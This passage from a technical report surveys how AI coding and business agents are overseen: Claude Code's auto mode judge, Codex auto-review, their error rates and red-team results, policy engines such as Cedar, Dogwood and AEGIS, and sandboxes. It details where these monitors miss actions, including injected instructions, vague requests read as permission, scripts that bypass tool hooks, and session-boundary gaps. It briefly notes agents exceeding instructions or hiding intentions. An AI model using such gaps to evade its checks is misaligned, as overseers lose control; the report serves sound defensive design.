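Anthropic gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and withholds nearly everything else. It removes the agent's own prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the results of tool calls because hostile instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic tried including the prose and the results, the judge became worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. Removing the user's messages made the judge let through a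 smaller share of forbidden actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This weakens the argument from context, because some of the information the platform holds is too dangerous to show to its own enforcer. The harness holds the invoice, but auto mode's judge would not receive it. A forged invoice therefore could not influence the judge directly, though it could still mislead the agent. The judge also could not check whether the invoice was for £2,400 or £240. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation. If an agent cancels a job by number, the judge cannot check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

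When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands control back to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that by default has no network access and allows changes only in specified folders. The agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends approval requests to a separate agent instead of a person.

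The sandbox keeps the judge's workload small. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the judge reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

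Codex's judge receives more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can also look things up but not change anything. OpenAI excludes the agent's hidden reasoning and doesn't explain why. Such a judge could compare the £2,400 with the invoice, which Claude Code's could not, but it could also be shown the text of a forged invoice.

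After a refusal, Codex receives the judge's rationale and an instruction to choose a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the judge reviews the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. Companies can set the policy centrally, and it overrides a user's own. In principle, the finance director could write the £5,000 rule into the judge's policy and the clerk could not override it, though code would still be more reliable for the addition.

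### The published error rates

The table gives the error rates the two companies have published for their own judges. The false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that the judge stopped.

| Judge | Test | Cases | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% | |
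| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | |
| Auto-review | Requests that OpenAI's users had approved | not given | | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceeded the request | not given | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through text the agent reads | not given | 0.7% | |
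| Auto-review | MonitoringBench, hard version | not given | 3.9% | |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative number because it comes from real sessions, but it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage was a choice to accept more than twice as many misses in order to cut false blocks to a twentieth. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but misclassified a vague request as permission for something drastic. A clerk's "pay whatever came in overnight" is similarly vague.

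OpenAI's figures are harder to assess without the sizes of the test sets. The 0.9% is also calculated as if users were right to approve every request they approved. Trębacz and colleagues list careless approval as a risk, so some of those refusals may have been right. The two companies' false-block rates are not comparable, because OpenAI's covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review stopped about 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox.

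### Later tests

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended it to every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

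The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so the 13.6% may understate the rate for people guarding their own systems. The decline over a session is more convincing evidence that repeated requests wear people down. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode is better than careful review, and it still advises customers to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

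Another test better supports the argument from context. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

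The harness can look up facts of this kind itself, so the judge does not have to take them from the agent or from a stranger's document. In the payment example, the harness would fetch the supplier's verified account number from the company's own records and place it beside the proposed payment.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. This is weak evidence about which judge is better, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, cutting the success rate against the OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has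 since released a newer version of auto-review. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports an OpenAI update of 5 August with safer review defaults for models that have strong hacking abilities.

Auto mode has done worse in outside tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes one that used deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

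*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness. A command to clear out old build files can delete only those files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a script that the command runs. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a judge a report of what happened. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 6.9% of cases when Caper ran as a hook in Claude Code, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though with another company's model as its judge. A platform can therefore host a better check than the one it ships with. Caper would not help with Harlow, because nobody can try out a real bank payment and then roll it back.

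### Vendors that keep governance in their own products

Like the coding-agent companies, Microsoft and Oracle build enforcement into the platform, according to Dunlap, a research director at GlobalData. Microsoft has been turning Copilot Studio from a tool for building agents into one that also governs them, and it spreads the controls across products such as Power Platform and Azure instead of selling a separate layer. Oracle includes governance as one of three parts of its Enterprise AI product, along with models and agents.

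On the other side, Dunlap lists four companies that sell a layer above the agents. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate applies policy to agents built with IBM's tools and several others. ServiceNow says its AI Control Tower covers every agent a company runs, whichever vendor built it. Salesforce offers Agent Fabric, and Boomi has bought a gateway company, Lunar.dev, to control agents' access to tools.

The division is less sharp than it looks. Microsoft describes its governance as extending to agents built by partners, and Copilot Studio can query an outside service before it runs a tool. IBM's layer is also a product for orchestrating agents. A company that bought it to supervise IBM agents would depend on one vendor for both the agents and their supervision, with whatever commercial incentives that brings. Dunlap observes that the vendors have largely agreed on common protocols for connecting agents,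 while the control layers above remain proprietary. A customer may therefore find it as hard to move its policies out of one of these layers as out of the platform.

### The same vendor in a separate process

The main objection to enforcement inside the platform is that an enforcer in the agent's own process shares that process's faults and privileges. This objection applies to AgentSpec, whose rules run in the same program that runs the agent. A bug that crashes the harness also stops the check, and an agent that can run code with the harness's privileges may be able to change the rules or the ledger they depend on. Such an enforcer fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

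The objection is about where the enforcer runs, though, and a platform's maker can run it elsewhere. In Claude Code the judge is a separate model, and Anthropic has been moving its reviews from requests sent by the user's copy of the program to checks on the company's own servers. If a server reviewing the session returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action. The sandbox for shell commands works independently of the judge, so a command the judge wrongly approves still can't reach anything the sandbox blocks. Codex also separates its judge from its sandbox. The judge can approve a particular action, but it can't widen the sandbox for the rest of the agent's work.

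Settings need protection too, especially because auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project without review. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it would start a session in auto mode or with permission checks turned off. Auto mode suspends rules that would let whole classes of programs skip the judge, and its default policy blocks changes to the agent's own permissions.

Some dependence remains because the harness on the user's machine has to carry out the server's refusals, and a compromised harness could run the action anyway. The judge and the agent also usually come from the same company and may have the same blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separate roles still help, because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the judge only has to decide whether the action should run. They also warn that auto-review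 does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, and report that human and automated testers sometimes misled the judge into approving commands. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) object more generally that a model acting as judge can offer no formal guarantee.

Some auto mode customers do not rely on the judge alone. In Vorwerck's account, which features customers that Anthropic chose, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings. Gusto routes its agents' tool calls through a separate proxy that limits what the agents may do before auto mode considers a call. The same division would suit the invoice agent. A model in the platform would judge whether the clerk asked for the payment, and a program beside the bank key would add up the payments.

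## The case for separating the rules from the point of enforcement

A company that checks payments both in the platform and beside the bank key has rules in two places, and adding a second platform creates a third. Supporters of the middle position would bring the rules together and leave enforcement where it is. The platform's hooks would send each proposed action to a policy engine outside the agent's own code, which would apply the rules and return a decision for the hooks to enforce.

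Microsoft argues for this separation on practical grounds. Developers currently put rules in prompts, in application code or in the hooks of one framework, so a company that uses several frameworks has to rewrite each rule for each of them. Its security staff also have no single place to read or change the rules. General-purpose policy engines keep rules together, but they have no model of an agent's loop, so they don't specify when to run a check, what information to collect for it or how to carry out the result.

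### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

To fill this gap, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification in 2026 as part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. The security team writes a manifest, a text file that lists the policies, the points at which to apply them and the tools they cover. The rules are in separate files. In Microsoft's example, they are written in Rego, the language of an established engine, Open Policy Agent.

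The host, meaning the program that runs the agent, can evaluate policies at eight points: when the agent starts, when the user's input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, before the final answer goes out, and when the agent shuts down. For Harlow's invoice the important check comes before the tool call. The host describes the situation, and the specification's software turns that description into a standard input, roughly like this:

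```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "kind": "tool_args",
      "value": { "supplier": "Harlow Print", "amount": 2400 } },
  "snapshot": { "requested_by": "clerk", "paid_today": 3200 },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": { "name": "pay_supplier" }
}
```

The target is what the policy reviews, here the payment details. The snapshot is the host's description of everything else, such as who made the request, what the agent has already done and which approvals it has. Annotations are findings that other services add before the policy runs, such as a classifier's result on whether a message contains sensitive data. The policy adds £2,400 to £3,200 and returns "deny". It could also return "allow", "warn" or "escalate", or have the host remove part of the content.

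The host, not the engine, stops the payment when it applies the engine's verdict, so the enforcement point remains in the platform, as it does in Copilot Studio. The specification makes the check fail closed if a policy crashes or evidence doesn't arrive. It also makes rules portable. In Microsoft's example, a Python program and a Node program load the same manifest and get the same verdict, so a company could change frameworks without rewriting the £5,000 limit.

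Whether the engine shares the agent's process depends on how the company installs it. In the Python example, the host loads the specification as a library and calls it directly. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the documentation for the wider toolkit, shows a refused call returning as an error in the same Python program. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, also places enforcement in the Python middleware rather than the operating system, and reports that the project recommends separate containers for agents. A container protects the rest of the machine from the agent, but not an engine running inside the same container. The toolkit can also run as a sidecar, which gives the engine its own process beside each agent, though the host must still send it the calls and apply its decisions.

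The toolkit's engine is also stateless (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the engine does not recognize when a series of individually permitted actions is harmful as a whole. Something outside the engine therefore has to supply the running total for Harlow at every check. The sample policy in the documentation defaults to "allow". If the company kept that setting and later gave its agent a tool for issuing refunds, the agent could use it unchecked until somebody wrote a rule for it.

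Still, the separation works between rival vendors. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a plug-in that runs Microsoft's rules at the hooks of Strands Agents, which comes from Amazon Web Services. Such products also have a gap to fill. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose specification recommends that the software ask users to confirm sensitive operations. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* points out that most MCP development kits leave this to the host application.

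### Cedar at the AgentCore gateway

AWS also takes the rules out of the agent's code, but it enforces them in a gateway rather than in the harness. The gateway is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents, and sits between the agents and their remote tools. It evaluates the rules and blocks calls that break them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks written into agents and tools are more robust than prompts but hard to audit when scattered across many services.

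The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway refuses every call that no "permit" rule covers. A "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The gateway also omits tools that the policy would always refuse from the list it gives the agent.

Because Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, AWS's software can convert a whole set of rules into formulas and search them for mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they give gold customers no refunds at all, though each rule looks sensible alone. In another example, an editor adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products, so that it covers only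 orders above 200 items. The analysis marks the new rule as more permissive, even though its extra length makes it look stricter, because it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused. Such warnings could help a finance director who edits payment rules.

Unfortunately Cedar can't express the limit on Harlow. It evaluates one request at a time, and a payment of £2,400 is below £5,000.

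### Dogwood and the daily limit

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds conditions about what an agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. A rule for the invoice agent, modelled on the examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* and with the gateway's identifier shortened, could read:

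```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_supplier",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    exists (supplierTotal: Long).
      (sum paid for (paid: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
        where (formerly within 24h (
          AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_supplier"::request{
            eventResource: resource,
            input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
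            input.amount: paid
          } && tp(moment)))) == supplierTotal
      && supplierTotal <= 5000
};
```

The top half restricts the rule to payments through one gateway. The bottom half adds up the payment requests for the same supplier over the past 24 hours, including the current one, and permits the call if the total is at most £5,000. Harlow's £2,400 brings the total to £5,600, so the permit does not apply and the gateway refuses the call by default. If the finance director later forbade payments to suppliers in a dispute, that rule would override this permit whatever the amount.

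Adding up payment requests instead of responses protects the limit when payments arrive almost together. In an AWS example that InfoQ retells, a rule that adds up responses allows three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. Counting requests also causes some false blocks. When the bank rejects a payment that the gateway approved, the amount still counts against Harlow for 24 hours. A ledger with reservations could release that amount.

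Cedar's analysis tools also can't analyze rules with conditions about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The company could formally check its simpler rules, but not the daily limit, the rule it most needs to get right.

A bigger problem is that the history in AgentCore covers a session, not a day. AWS's *Temporal policies* defines a session as a series of calls that carry the same identifier, which the caller supplies. If the agent paid Harlow £3,200 in one session this morning and the clerk's request starts another, the total begins at zero and the gateway permits the £2,400, although the rule is correct. AWS cautions that such limits suit cooperative callers and are not a hard cap. For the limit to cover the whole day, software outside the agent's control would have to put all the day's payments into the same session, and the gateway and its tools would have to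 be in one AWS account and region. Changing a history rule also ends the open sessions, so setting a new limit at noon would erase the morning's total.

Dogwood is better at making one call depend on an earlier one. One of AWS's rules permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup in the session returned, a check that Claude Code's judge cannot make. For the invoice agent, the lookup would be in the company's supplier records, and the gateway would refuse an account number that the model had made up.

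### Strands Box

AWS followed in October 2026 with a design that applies Dogwood rules on the user's own machine. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox with four checkpoints, for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. At each checkpoint, a local Dogwood engine evaluates the action and allows it only if a rule permits it. The checkpoints write to a shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it read the data with a shell command or a Python script.

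OpenShell's standard rules lack this memory. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote about the design, gives a $100 daily cap on a payments service as one example. As in OpenShell, the agent holds only placeholders for the keys the operator has configured. When a rule blocks a web request, the reply names the rule.

If the company gives the agent direct access to its folder of invoices, the operating system, not the engine, controls that access, and the history doesn't record when the agent reads an invoice. Anderson's requirement that an enforcer be small also counts against the design, because the company now also has to trust the shell and Python interpreters. Brooker accepts this trade-off and warns that "more code means more opportunity for bugs". Here, bugs could let actions escape the policy. Strands Box is a preview and runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips.

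Sistla and colleagues, who built a competing system at Google DeepMind, wanted to compare the two systems but could not because the built-in shell did not support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python, which their benchmarks needed. They also object that a history of calls contains only what the software recorded, and that a Dogwood rule can follow data through only a fixed number of steps.

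### One layer for fourteen frameworks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports measurements of a design that separates the hook from the decision. The developer adds two lines of code that modify the libraries the agent uses to contact its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library sends the call to a separate server and suspends the agent until the server answers. The system supports nine Python frameworks, four JavaScript or TypeScript frameworks, and Go.

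The server first extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including deeply nested text. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks, in seven categories such as database injection and access to password files, and then applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to review it.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers chose the 48 from documented techniques of the sort its patterns cover. Even a random sample of 48 with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. AEGIS also stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.

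On a local installation, the check added 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. AgentSpec's rules, which run inside the harness, were about five milliseconds faster. The set-ups differ, but the gap is small enough that speed is a poor reason to keep decisions inside the platform, at least when the server is nearby.

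None of this would stop the payment to Harlow. The policies check the contents of a single call, so they could cap one payment at £5,000 but could not keep a daily total. The server limits how many calls an agent makes per minute, but it does not add up the payment amounts.

### How independent each design is

The table shows how each design scores on the five senses of independence. "Possible" means the design allows that kind of independence, but the company has to arrange it.

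| Design | Own process and privileges | Other administrators | Other owner | Own information | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Specification, loaded as a library | no | possible | possible | only if the company connects an outside source | yes |
| Cedar at the AgentCore gateway | yes | possible | not for agents that AWS hosts | the caller's verified identity | yes |
| Dogwood at the AgentCore gateway | yes | possible | not for agents that AWS hosts | identity, and the session's calls and results | yes |
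| Strands Box | yes | possible | possible | actions at its four checkpoints | yes |
| AEGIS | the server, but not the hook | possible | yes | no | yes |

All five score well on judgement because they can apply coded rules without consulting the agent's model, but they are weaker on information. All five also allow separate administration, which is the main benefit of the middle position. The finance director can own the £5,000 rule whoever supplies the software.

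In Microsoft's design, the policy is evaluated only against the snapshot. If the snapshot omits a payment, failing closed does not help, because nothing has failed. The company can reduce this dependence by connecting the bank's ledger as a source of annotations, so that the £3,200 comes from the bank. The host still supplies the payment details and has to run the check. AEGIS similarly depends on its modified library, which Yuan and colleagues treat as trusted, and it does not cover calls that the agent makes outside that library.

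### Restrictions lost in translation

A rule can also lose part of its meaning between the policy file and the component that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the credential that the system issues for the mail service only records a general permission to send mail. Although every component does its own job correctly, the mail service would accept the credential as valid and deliver anything to anyone.

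They state the condition that would prevent this. Let *P* be the approved policy and ⟦*P*⟧ the set of effects it allows. Let *M*(*P*) be the credentials and rules that implement the policy, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) all the effects that those controls allow in practice. A mail server handles addresses and message contents, while the policy is about a summary and a person, so a mapping α translates the practical effects into the policy's terms. The restriction survives translation if

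α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

or in words, if everything the controls let through is something the policy allows. The general mail permission fails this test because it lets through a message to Bob. The condition runs in one direction only. Controls that block some permitted actions still satisfy it, at a cost in useful work.

For a limit on a running total, the sets contain whole histories of payments, and the Dogwood rule shows how a translation can be too strict in one respect and too loose in another. The finance director's limit applies to a calendar day, while the rule uses the past 24 hours. Normally, all of a day's payments fall within the 24 hours before the last one, so the rule's time window lets through no more than the director intended. But it can block payments the director would allow. If Harlow received £4,000 at four o'clock on Monday afternoon, it can receive only £1,000 on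 Tuesday morning. AWS plans to add windows that follow the clock. The session boundary causes the more dangerous error, which is to allow too much. Two sessions can each permit £4,000, and α translates the pair into a history in which Harlow receives £8,000 in a day, which ⟦*P*⟧ does not contain.

The mapping can be wrong. If Harlow has two bank accounts and the rule adds up payments by account number, the controls allow £5,000 to each, so somebody has to record that both accounts belong to one supplier. Units cause similar trouble when two platforms share a rule. Microsoft tests that its software returns identical verdicts for identical snapshots, but those tests cannot detect that one platform gives amounts in pounds and the other in pence. A rule with a limit of 500,000 pence would let through a total of £5,600 from the platform that uses pounds, because it would treat the total as 5,600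 pence.

Software can sometimes check the condition automatically. Zhou and Zhang require that the policy and the tool's effects both fit a suitably restricted logic, that the mapping never understates an effect, and that the tool cannot act outside the check. They suggest that one way to meet these requirements is to give each tool a contract listing the data it may send, who may receive it and what it may change. The contract would need revising whenever the tool changed. If the payment tool began sending copies of invoices to an analytics company, its name and inputs would stay the same, but the clerk's approval might no longer cover what it did.

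### Three missing standards

A company can work through these problems for one platform, but repeating the work for each new platform is expensive. Forrester argued in spring 2026 that companies have to repeat it because three standards are missing.

One is for telemetry, the records software produces about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, an open project, has conventions for recording model calls, agent creation and tool use. They were still experimental when Forrester wrote, and they did not cover which business policy applied to an action or how to link records from different orchestration layers. A standard log could show that the payment tool ran, but not that it ran under a £5,000 limit.

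Forrester considers the lack of a portable agent identity more serious, because the other two standards depend on it. Such an identity would record which model an agent uses, which tools it may call, what it may spend and how it must behave, and stay with the agent from development into use. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which helps agents coordinate, cover parts of this. Without a common identity, an enforcer has no standard way to establish that the accounts agent and the purchasing agent draw on the same limit. The US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre took comments until 2 April on a paper about identity and authorization for agents.

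Platforms still lack a common format for exchanging policies and events, and Forrester found no standard for either. If the finance director lowers Harlow's limit to £3,000, the change should reach every platform as an instruction its software can apply. A platform that detects an agent behaving oddly should be able to send back a signal that leads to the agent's suspension.

Some pieces of this now exist. Microsoft's manifest gives different frameworks a common way to apply a policy. InfoQ reports that the MCP version of 28 July 2026 requires each call to name its tool in a header, so an ordinary web gateway can identify the tool. Microsoft's toolkit lists Cedar as a policy language it accepts, so a simple rule might work in both Microsoft's and AWS's software. The daily limit would be harder to reuse, because it needs Dogwood and a session that lasts all day at AWS, but a total in the host's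 snapshot in Microsoft's design. The company would have to write the limit twice and check that both versions mean the same thing.

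## Whether every action can be made to pass through a separate enforcer

An enforcer can stop only the actions that reach it. Anderson's panel wanted the check to run every time, a requirement that security engineers now call complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang explain that agents make this requirement harder to meet because one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services, and checking the action does not check all of its effects.

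Suppose the invoice agent also has a tool for running scripts, which it normally uses to tidy spreadsheets. The clerk asks it to pay the overnight invoices, and it writes a short program to handle them as a batch. An agent that is working properly could do this, since a batch program is a sensible way to handle forty invoices. The program sends the bank a request to pay Harlow Print £2,400, but the harness receives only the command "run script". A rule attached to the payment tool therefore never runs, and Harlow's total for the day reaches £5,600.

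### Six places to stop one script

A hook in the harness can block the command before the script starts. It can also read the script first, but the script may take the supplier and the amount from a spreadsheet that it opens later. The hook can therefore ban scripts or allow them, but it cannot reliably enforce the £5,000 limit on them.

When a script contacts a bank directly, a tool gateway doesn't receive the request. AgentCore's gateway, for instance, checks only the calls that agents send through it.

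A network proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through, does receive the request. Programs normally encrypt web traffic, so a proxy that only forwards it can read little more than the bank's address and the size of the message. If the company installs the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine, the proxy can usually decrypt the request, read the £2,400 and encrypt the request again before sending it to the bank.

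The script makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data. A check on these calls can detect that the script is contacting the bank and refuse the connection. It usually can't read the amount, because the script encrypts its message before handing it to the kernel.

A custodian keeps the bank key away from both the agent and the script. The script can connect to the bank, but the bank rejects any request without the key. To pay anyone, the script has to send the custodian a request with the supplier and the amount in readable form.

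The bank receives the request whatever route it takes, and can refuse it if it exceeds a daily limit per payee. The bank cannot tell that a script sent the request or whether the clerk wanted it.

Only a decrypting proxy, the custodian and the bank can apply the £5,000 rule to this payment. To do so, the proxy and the custodian need a record of the morning's £3,200. The hook can only forbid scripts, and the system-call check can only stop them from reaching the bank. These restrictions may be enough if the company wants all payments to go through the payment tool anyway.

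| Where the enforcer sits | What it can inspect | What it misses | What the company must trust | Is the platform's cooperation necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | tool names, arguments and the conversation | what a program does once it is running | the harness, including the copies that run sub-agents | yes |
| Tool gateway | calls to the tools behind it, with their arguments | local tools and direct connections | the gateway, and whatever stops agents going around it | yes, to send calls to it |
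| Network proxy | destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | actions that stay on the machine | the proxy, and the firewall that forces traffic through it | no, if the company runs the machine |
| System calls | processes, files and connections | the purpose of an action, and encrypted contents | the kernel and the monitoring software | no, if the company runs the machine |
| Custodian of the key | every request that needs the key | actions that need no key, or that use another copy of it | the custodian, and the description of the request | only to send requests without the key |
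| Service that owns the resource | every request that arrives | the invoice and the clerk's request | the service | no |

### What a hook or a gateway receives

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three widely used agent frameworks (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) to check whether they authorize each tool call again, with its actual arguments, before running it. It found that by default all three control which tools an agent has but do not authorize each call. An agent with a payment tool can therefore attempt any payment the tool accepts, unless the developer adds a check.

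A separate enforcer is not difficult to add. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds one to Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, without changing Pi's code. Its check runs before each tool and can block the call and return the reason to the model. Three of Pi's four tools read, write or edit a file, and each call includes the file's path, which the check can compare with a list of permitted folders. The fourth runs shell commands, and its only argument is a string. The check recognizes some common commands for searching and listing files, but when the string starts a program, the check can determine little about what the program will do. The developer also has to confirm that the hook that runs the check works in each framework and that sub-agents have their own records of what they may do.

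*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that a security boundary must examine the operation that would actually run, along with the caller and the resource. Its experiments with MCP servers also found that permission for a single call does not restrict what the call carries, so sensitive content can travel as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. This limit also applies to gateways. A gateway that checks only the supplier and the amount of a payment to Harlow, for example, would forward whatever the agent put in the reference field. In the experiments, stricter permissions sometimes blocked legitimate variations in a call.

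### Confining the tool servers

The script needs a network connection, and the company can block that connection without understanding the script. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's privileges. AgentBound runs each one in a separate container that starts with no permissions.

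Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent launches the server, the user approves specifics, such as one folder and one web address. AgentBound installs the server's software, looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and sets the container's firewall to allow traffic only to those addresses. The server needs no changes. If the company's script tool runs this way without permission to reach the bank, the script fails when it tries to connect.

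The payment tool needs access to the bank, and AgentBound can't control how much the tool pays once it has that access. In the paper's tests, AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to access files, commands or addresses outside the permissions. It did not stop an attack that changed the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer, because the transfer still went to a permitted address. It also left open a flaw in how one server handled database queries, because that server needed access to its database.

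Confinement slows operations only slightly, adding an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, but a server usually starts once per session. Writing the manifests is the larger burden, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They report that 80.9% were correct, but that figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections. They had asked the developers of 96 servers, about three quarters of whom did not respond. Their own comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers is better evidence. The drafts matched on 787 of 816 entries, and 23 of the 29 mismatches were missing permissions, which would break a tool rather than expose the company.

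AgentBound's protection depends on Docker, which runs the containers, and on the Linux kernel. A flaw in either could let a server escape its container.

### Rules for system calls

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent can attack any security mechanism and that something it reads will eventually turn it malicious. They therefore check system calls, which every program must make to use files, networks and other processes.

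The operator writes rules about what each part of the system may do to each file, process or connection. For a folder called /secure, the rule is

Path(*e*) ∈ /secure/* ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = ∅

which means that for any file *e* in the folder, the set *P* of things the agent may do to it is empty. Scripts that the agent writes or downloads run in a sandbox of their own, under the rule

*P*(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Agent)

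so a script never has more permissions than the agent that started it. Before the agent runs, a solver checks the operator's configuration for violations of these rules.

A compiler then translates each permission into system calls. Linux often has two calls for nearly the same job, such as "open" and "openat", and the translation has to cover both. One call can also need two permissions. "Sendfile" copies a file straight into a network connection, so it requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection.

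ClawLess checks the agent's system calls as it runs, using BPF programs, which are small programs loaded into the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. One program runs at the start of every system call and passes the call to a handler for its type. The handler for reading a file, for example, looks up which file the call refers to and compares it with the rules. An operator can replace a handler without stopping the agent. ClawLess also runs the agent on gVisor, a program that does most of the real kernel's work for the agent, so that flaws in the real kernel are harder to reach.

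With these rules, the company could let the payment tool contact the bank but block the scripts' sandbox from doing so. The batch program would start but fail to connect, whatever language the agent wrote it in.

ClawLess is a promising design with little evidence behind it so far. Lu and colleagues describe BPF's overhead as minimal, but they do not report measuring ClawLess's own overhead or testing whether it blocks attacks. Their sample handler ends at the check and does not show how a refusal stops the call. The "formally verified" part is the policy. They assume that the software enforcing it has no flaws, and admit that no such flawless software exists in practice.

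The kernel records more than the harness does, about seven processes for each logged action by Sysdig's own count. But Sysdig's product also collects tool names and arguments from inside the harness, Help Net Security reports, because monitoring processes doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The product blocks forbidden actions before they run and kills the process if one gets past. Killing the process stops a payment only if the request hasn't been sent yet.

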